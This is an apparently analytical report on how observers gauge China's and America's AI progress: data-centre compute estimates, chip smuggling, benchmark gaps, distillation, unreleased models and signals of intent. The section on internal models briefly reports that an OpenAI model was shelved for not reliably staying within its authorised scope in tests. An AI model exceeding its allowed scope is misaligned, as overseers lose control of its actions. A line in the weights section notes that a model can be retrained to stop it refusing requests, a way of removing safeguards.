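| Share of the site given to one run | Half | All | All |
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The high figure is nearly seven times the low one, even though the power is the same in every column. If the power estimate could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

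Two analysts' estimates can also differ by a factor of two because they count different operations. The 10¹⁵ in the example is close to an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch counts operations on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, because it believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. It puts an H100's speed at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. At the same utilisation, using that figure would roughly double every total in the table.

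Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the method to a Chinese site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch judged that the first building was running by June 2025 because coloured smears in an image showed some of its fans turning. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above that building's cooling towers, but a crane still stood over the second building. By May, cars were parked in front of the second building and its fans were turning too. Epoch had only seven high-resolution images of the site, so a building may have started up weeks or months before the first image that showed it running.

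By August 2026 Epoch AI put Horinger at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips together match the peak 8-bit speed of 81,000 H100s. If they all worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly half that in 16-bit arithmetic. That is a lot of compute, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Horinger at only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

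Electrical power alone would be a poor basis for comparing the two countries' sites. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts of IT power, about 1.4 times as much as Horinger, but about 2.5 times as many H100-equivalents, at 199,000. Google's chips provide more computing power per megawatt than Huawei's, so an analyst who got the type of chip wrong could make a larger error than one who miscounted the fans.

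### Why compute limits capability without measuring it

These calculations give an upper limit on how much training one site can do in a given time. A developer may be able to spread a run over several sites, so an analyst needs to know about all of them to set a limit for the rival as a whole. Even a correct total in FLOP is only a rough guide to the resulting model's capabilities. Outsiders can judge those better by testing the model once the developer releases it.

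Better algorithms let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Using data from 2012 to 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This means that efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Satellite images would not show whether a rival's unpublished methods were one year ahead of everyone else's, but at these rates such a lead would let it do with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP what others would need between 1.1 × 10²⁷ and 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match.

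Even the idea of a single yearly rate may be too simple. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. An improvement measured on a small model may therefore be worth more or less on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Scher also notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. If the effect is small, a country with few chips could be closer to AGI than outsiders would infer from its data centres.

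A data centre full of AI chips may not be used for training. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. People familiar with the plan said DeepSeek would use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train on them. An analyst who saw only the building could run the calculation above and wrongly infer that DeepSeek was planning a very large training run. DeepSeek could also decide to train on the chips after they arrive, and the building might look no different from outside.

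The make of a site's chips is a clue to what the site is used for. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reported that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and worse documentation. So a large site with Huawei chips probably spends most of its time serving customers rather than training models. This is weak evidence, and it will get weaker if American export controls force Chinese developers to train on Huawei chips.

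### How much computing power China has

Adding up known buildings doesn't work well for China because public catalogues miss too many of them. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026) say to treat the Chinese figures they take from Epoch's data as lower bounds. An analyst can instead count the chips China has bought legally, smuggled in, made, or rented abroad.

Aqib Zakaria did this in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology.

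| Where the compute comes from | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

His colleague Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino admits that his method involved more guesswork and that both of them might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Zakaria says he would be "shocked" if the total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude, which is more cautious than his own 90% range.

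The figures for **legal imports** are the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies whose accounts show sales to China. However, measuring these imports in H100-equivalents can understate a chip's usefulness. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 but a great deal of memory bandwidth. It counts as a small fraction of an H100, though Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users.

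The sources largely agree on Chinese chip production so far. Zakaria, using Epoch's data, counts about 1.25 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's Ascend shipments at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, or about 1.3 million in total. But Zakaria calls it an open question how good Huawei's hardware and software are, so an estimate based on advertised speeds may overstate what China can do with the chips.

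Forecasts of Huawei's output vary more, but they all put it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei at less than half of Nvidia's output. The main constraint for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would still produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

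American export policy could change China's total computing power faster than Huawei's factories can. The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that a January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, mostly H200s. That would give Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in a year. The Hudson Institute quotes the same think tank's estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

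**Smuggling** is hard to estimate because the people involved try to hide it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under export control. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Overall, it estimated that about 140,000 chips of all kinds were smuggled in 2024, with a range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

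Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is higher than ChinaTalk's total. Epoch started with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of allegedly diverted or missing chips. Its central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

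Most of the gap between Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the mix of chips. Epoch thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, which are much faster than H100s. A single court case can also change these estimates considerably. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about US$2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Trade statistics offer some support for large-scale smuggling. China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only US$0.6 billion.

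Rented compute is the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end would be almost half of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide. Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. This objection seems weak, since a run that stays inside one Malaysian data centre hardly depends on its link to China. A commenter on the article thought Chinese restrictions on exporting users' data were a bigger obstacle.

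Much of this uncertainty comes from what American cloud companies don't disclose and has little to do with Chinese secrecy. The companies know who their direct customers are, but when Zakaria asked the four largest what share of their computing power served firms based in China, none would say. He wants Washington to require cloud companies to identify their customers. That would probably reduce the uncertainty about China's total more than any satellite could, and it wouldn't require spying in China.

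The published figures for China's share of world compute differ mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting only chips made by Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and excluding smuggled ones. Epoch's customs data suggest that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. Zakaria estimates China's share at about 14% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. That falls to about 9% without rented chips, and to about 6% without smuggled chips and those from China's smaller manufacturers as well. The last figure is close to Epoch's 5%, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Zakaria took many of his figures from Epoch.

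Another reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official Chinese speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which reportedly includes a figure of 1.59 million petaFLOPS of AI compute by the end of 2025 (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If those are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they are 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000.

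### The chance of missing an undeclared site

Analysts find most sites because somebody has announced or reported them. A government that feared a secret AGI project would want to know whether it could find a large site that nobody had mentioned.

Larger data centres are easier to detect. Epoch AI says it is hard to hide the massive chillers that a large AI site needs. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect a data centre of 10 megawatts, and a 300-megawatt site is 30 times that size. But Epoch warns that its searches can miss obscure data centres, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

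*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that covert data centres may be difficult to detect. It recommends tracking chips from the factory instead, because few companies can make them.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie propose combining a register of chips with active searches by national intelligence agencies. They expect that some people would still obtain small amounts of unregistered compute, though probably not enough to undermine control of the most powerful models. Their proposal assumes an international agreement, so a state acting alone would have to rely on searches without the register.

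Without a register, counting chips cannot rule out a secret site. If each of the 200,000 chips in the worked example matched an H100, together they would be about 7% of Zakaria's estimate for China. His 90% range is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 15 such sites. Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone is wide enough for six.

These writers offer judgements and size thresholds rather than measured detection rates, and the rate matters a great deal when a search finds nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a secret site exists. If its search would find such a site 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If the search would succeed only half the time, the chance falls to about 5%, which might not reassure a nervous government.

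### What Chinese observers can learn about American sites

Chinese analysts can apply the same methods to the United States, usually with better sources. American local governments often put permits online, and Epoch publishes its estimates openly. Its figures for Omaha draw on regulatory filings as well as satellite images. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, TechSpot reports that Epoch used land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and aerial images to estimate 691 megawatts and US$18 billion in construction costs.

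Companies also publish a lot of information themselves. Crusoe, a developer of the Abilene site, has published the site's power capacity and number of chips, and Elon Musk has posted repeatedly about the Colossus data centres. SemiAnalysis sells companies a more detailed model of the industry, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

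By contrast, Epoch had to work out Horinger's future partly from a local government notice that one building had passed its completion checks. It assumed that installing the servers would take three more months. An American analyst studying China will often have to make guesses like this where a Chinese analyst studying the United States could look up a permit.

Chinese observers will probably still struggle to find out who uses an American site and for what. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from larger companies, and the terms for any one building are often secret. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers, so a Chinese analyst can now at least start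 from published estimates.

Estimates of a rival's computing power go out of date quickly. Epoch reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, a year-old Chinese estimate of the largest American site's capacity will be too low by a factor of about three.

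## What released models show and what they hide

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can measure what it can do instead of guessing from the developer's chips and buildings. They usually test it on a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers, and count how many it solves. Many newer benchmarks let the model use tools and work through dozens of steps, so the score also depends on which tools and instructions the tester chooses and how much the tester lets the model write.

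A rival can learn much more from a model's weights (its trained parameters) than from access through a website. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on cloud servers that CAISI controlled (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It used Z.ai's recommended settings and repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up properly. Because the model ran on those servers, Z.ai could not record the private test questions, block CAISI or swap the model halfway through. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, and can count its parameters, which helps estimate how much compute was used to train it.

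A tester without the weights has less control. Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights up to eleven days later. Before that deadline, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They report that K3's hosting setup limited them to a selection of their cyber tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

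Open weights can still be hard to use. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists 64 or more accelerators for running them. That much hardware is too expensive for most hobbyists but not for a government.

### What the American government found

The 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. That September, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. Because the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates", there is reason to read the scores as well as the press release.

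American models do not score higher on every test. Two months later CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solved 40.0% of the hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, but it beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament.

The most detailed comparison of this kind is of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks. To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical model from exam design. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

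p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks also used questions that are not public. On one of them, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

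CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 puts both Chinese models beside newer American ones, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8:

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 42% | 44% | 61% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | Public | 75% | 74% | 87% | 81% |
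| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 39% | 32% | 48% | 71% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | Public | 99% | 97% | 97% | 100% |

The science and mathematics tests hardly separate the models any more, because every model scores at least 90% on them. GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 6 points on the public software test but by 36 points on the private one, PortBench. This may be because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on problems that anyone can download. But the gap is also large on the hacking challenges, which are public, so PortBench may instead be a harder kind of task.

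CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but ordinary customers cannot get those versions, and neither can a Chinese laboratory that wants to repeat the tests. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied, so a careless or hostile tester could easily make a rival's model look worse than it is.

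Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the joint cyber tests but was well behind the leading American models. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control by running code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

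### Why estimates of the gap differ

CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, though its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy for open models.

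Politicians and journalists have an even wider choice of figures. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) contrasts Stanford's AI Index, which suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American lead, with David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who put that lead at six to nine months.

**The choice of tasks** explains part of the spread. In Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's cyber index shows a longer gap than its general one, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. K3 also looked much stronger outside cyber. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular public ranking of text models. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according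 to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many companies also buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The article calls this an industry standard and does not single out Chinese developers, but it says the model GLM-5.3 is narrower than its American rivals. Benchmarks also go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says simple multiple-choice questions and single programming functions once defined the frontier, so a laboratory could catch up on those tests while falling behind on newer work.

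A gap between models can look small or large depending on how the percentage is calculated. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4, which also means that DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. By late November the leading Chinese model was 28% behind on a different index, by Artificial Analysis, with 47 points to 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Between the two comparisons, American developers had released new models and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

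**Release dates** affect estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models, so an estimate made just after a big Chinese release will be shorter than one made just before it. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and counts how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model. It averaged seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026, but ranged from 4 to 14 months.

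The scores are also less precise than the estimates in months imply. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models in that data, scored 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. That interval includes the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and GPT-5.2, released a little over ten months later in December.

The same gap in points can convert into two different gaps in time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in 2026, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took roughly eight months to cover that distance, but Epoch's average lag is four months. The two figures probably differ because a single strong American release can add several points to the gap overnight, while the lag in time grows only a day at a time.

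Analysts often use open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese ones, since most leading Chinese models are open. This fails when a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, as Alibaba did with the larger Qwen 4. Testers with private questions also often run open models on another company's servers rather than use the Chinese developer's own service. *How far behind are open models?* points out that small faults in that company's setup can lower a model's score and make the gap look larger. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights itself.

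Six to eight months is a more believable estimate of the general gap in mid-2026 than two months, because CAISI used private questions and chose its tests beforehand. Epoch's estimate of four months also deserves some weight, because it averages over many days and does not come from a government with an interest in the answer. None of these sources supports a claim that China is years behind.

### When a model has learned from its rival

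When a developer has distilled its model from a rival's, tests correctly show what the model can do, but a watcher may wrongly conclude that the developer could have got there alone. A country whose models are six months behind because it copies well may find it much harder to take the lead than one that is six months behind through its own research, because there is nobody ahead of the leader to learn from.

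Distillation can also mislead an analyst who tries to infer compute from capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and asks whether distillation and talent can make up for the difference. If they can, a strong Chinese model is poor evidence of a large hidden data centre.

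Uneven scores may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at cyberattacks. This is plausible because American services refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But a company that spent less effort on cyber would produce the same pattern.

A better test is whether the gap grows when copying becomes harder. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, a month after the US government issued an advisory on the practice. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to about nine months, from three to six, if distillation became less useful. The article also treats a gap of six to seven months as general, although the figure appears to be Barry's estimate for cyber alone. Several leading Chinese laboratories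 deny that they owe their progress to distillation. The US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad at the time, so if the gap does grow, analysts will struggle to tell which measure caused it.

### The DeepSeek surprise

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington and Wall Street in January 2025, although the company had published a good deal beforehand. It had described its cost-saving methods in a paper on its V2 model in May 2024. On 20 November it put a preview called R1-Lite on its website and reported mathematics results close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, which had been released ten weeks earlier and was the first widely known model to reason at length before answering. Also in November, ChinaTalk published an English translation of an interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was aiming for AGI and was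 short of chips rather than money.

In the last week of December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report and the weights of V3, the model on which it built R1. The full R1 followed on 20 January. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, reducing the company's value by almost US$600 billion. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

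Some people had noticed earlier. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, said on American television in December 2024 that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in six months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote after the crash that his company had noticed V3 a month before and that others should have too. He thought DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls, but his estimate is close to what CAISI later found for V4 Pro.

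Much of the shock came from a claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for only US$5.6 million. The figure comes from the V3 report, which multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of US$2 an hour. The report states that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the cost of buying the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over US$500 million on hardware over its history.

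An outsider could check whether the smaller figure was believable. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip-hours come to about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip would have had to do 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a third of the top 16-bit speed of the H800 chips DeepSeek used, which is normal utilisation for a large training run. The figure is therefore credible as the cost of one run, but it leaves out the other costs of catching up with OpenAI.

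Public sources showed that a Chinese company had a strong reasoning model. They did not reveal how many chips DeepSeek owned, how much it had spent on failed experiments, or whether it had trained on OpenAI's outputs, as OpenAI alleged at the end of January. A spy might have answered those questions. But the people who were most surprised had mostly missed published papers, and many then misread the one that gave the training cost. This supports Hannas and Chang's complaint that the United States employs too few people to read Chinese science, even though DeepSeek wrote its reports in English.

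The surprise has also changed how Americans interpret later evidence. In Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a researcher of Chinese AI policy argues that many people in Washington still distrust benchmarks that show China behind, because they suspect it has a hidden advantage. She thinks many of them mistake announced ambitions for achievements. If she is right, another accurate measurement of the gap will do little to reassure a government that expects to be surprised again.

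### Models that stay inside the company

A released model shows the least that its developer can do. OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 through its own service two days later. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scored 139.6 and GPT-5 scored 150, so anyone who had judged OpenAI by its open model would have badly underestimated it.

Models in internal deployment can cause the same error for much longer. The Next Web reported that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a mathematician in Beijing can verify those results without access to the model. OpenAI acknowledged that the other results could contain errors. OpenAI also decided what to publish, and outsiders cannot give the model new problems. A foreign analyst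 can be confident that the model is strong at mathematics, but has little evidence of its ability in other fields.

Outsiders learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from the press. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anyone who tested the public GPT-6 Astra that autumn was therefore testing a model whose successor OpenAI already had. If more capable models are also harder to make safe, developers will probably wait longer to release their best ones, and public tests will become a worse guide to their progress.

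This affects the estimates of the gap between the two countries, which compare release dates. Suppose American developers keep a model inside for a time A before releasing it, and Chinese developers do so for a time C. Then:

real gap = gap between releases + A − C

If the public gap is six months, the American delay three months and the Chinese delay one month, the real gap is eight months. If the Chinese delay were eight months, the real gap would be only one month. These delays are made up because neither country's companies publish them systematically. A secret project that never releases anything would not appear in the calculation.

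Chinese companies have probably released most models soon after finishing them, because they compete fiercely and gain attention by releasing early. But outsiders know little about what these companies are holding back, and may even use an unreleased model without knowing who made it. On 20 August 2026 Z.ai put a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Users spent six days guessing whether a Western or a Chinese laboratory had made it, until Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). Z.ai had earlier tested GLM-5 under the name Pony Alpha. These episodes show that Z.ai finishes models before it announces them, but only by days or weeks.

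Company accounts help a little. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, and News Anyway reports that it spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, up 45% in a year. The total does not show how much of this went to unreleased models. China has drafted limits on exporting model weights, which could leave foreign testers with only website access, or none.

American developers tell outsiders more in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic published one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and two weeks later Axios reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release the two models. A Chinese analyst could read about their abilities without being able to use them freely. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was also useful to such an analyst, because it includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview with safeguards switched off, such as 80%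 on PortBench. However, developers write most system cards for models they are about to release, and they choose which results to include.

Disclosure laws in California and China give the public less information about internal models than about released ones. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public. Foreign analysts can use China's published lists of approved services to see which models have reached the Chinese public, but a model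 that a company uses only for its own research need not appear on them.

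## Reading intentions from research, plans and speeches

Chips and test scores are evidence of what a rival can do. Most public evidence of what its leaders want comes from scientific papers, state plans, speeches and articles in the party press. The writers usually know that foreigners read these texts, and some have reasons to exaggerate or mislead.

### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, divided evidence about a state into signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on a shared understanding between sender and receiver, such as a promise or a diplomatic note. An honest government and a lying one can send it equally easily. An index is a statement or action that the observer believes is tied to the sender's real capabilities or intentions, and therefore hard to fake.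 A speech about peaceful AI is a signal, while a remark a minister makes when he thinks nobody is listening is an index. Jervis warned that states also manipulate indices once they learn what their rivals are watching.

Later scholars, including James Fearon, studied signals that people believe because they are costly. Suppose a government would gain 10 units if its rival believed that it had no secret AGI project. Letting inspectors in costs it 2 units if it has no project and 30 if it has one, because the inspectors would find it. Only the government without a project gains from the visit, so the invitation is good evidence. A signal separates the two kinds of government when:

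cost to the honest < gain from being believed < cost to the dishonest

A speech fails this test because both governments could easily give it. China spends heavily on AI, but that spending is about as expensive for a government that wants AGI as for one that wants better factories. It shows that Beijing is serious about AI, but not which of the two it wants. Much of the dispute about China's intentions is over evidence of this kind.

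Leaders and intelligence services also look at different evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions of the other side's leaders and on evidence that fit what they already believed, while intelligence services paid most attention to the other side's military forces.

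Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. If Yarhi-Milo's pattern holds, the president will give that conversation much more weight than his agencies do.

### What the CSET studies counted

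Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET have made the most detailed public attempt to judge China's aims from its science. In their 2022 survey, *China's Advanced AI Research*, they set out to identify who in China was working towards general AI and what steps they were taking. They mostly avoided the term AGI because it suggests a copy of the human mind, and looked for work on software that can function on its own in new situations.

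CSET lists five possible routes to such software. Developers could imitate intelligent behaviour with algorithms, reverse-engineer the brain, run something like evolution at high speed, build a kind of intelligence unlike ours, or connect people to machines through brain-computer interfaces. The survey groups Chinese work into mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces.

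It describes the work of about 30 organisations, which CSET chose for their standing, achievements, published research and stated aims. One entry covers a national laboratory led by the search company Baidu, which announced in 2017 that it would "build a research platform for general AI". The team put its data into the prototype watchboard. They designed the database so that later studies could add to it, and published a list of indicators and keywords to watch for. They acknowledged they might have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory.

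Because declarations of intent helped an organisation get into the survey, the survey could not test whether the declarations were sincere. The team's 2023 review, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, attempts that test with papers from 2018 to 2022, the years after China's State Council issued its *New Generation AI Development Plan*. CSET divided the likely precursors of AGI into twelve topics, such as reasoning, memory, perception and robots that learn from their surroundings. The first searches produced about 500 papers. To decide which authors to follow up, the team gave each paper a score:

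score = 2E + J + F + C + D

E is 1 if the team's subject expert thought the paper significant, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if a national body funded the work. J, C and D are each 1 if the paper was in the top half for journal rank, citations and downloads respectively. If a paper scored at least 3, the team looked for more work by its authors. The expert's approval and one other point were therefore enough, and a paper without that approval could still qualify by scoring on three of the other four measures.

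This step added about 130 papers and brought the total to 506 after the team removed irrelevant ones. Further searches brought the final total to 850. The papers covered all twelve topics, and another 61 discussed AGI in general. More than 2,000 people wrote them. The team recorded 1,760 Chinese authors, of whom 245 had at least two papers and 32 had at least five.

Peking University had 153 papers, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation 152 and Tsinghua University 139. CSET calculates that five Beijing institutions account for 70% of the collection, but it gets this figure by adding their separate totals. A paper with authors at two of the five would count twice, so the real share is probably lower.

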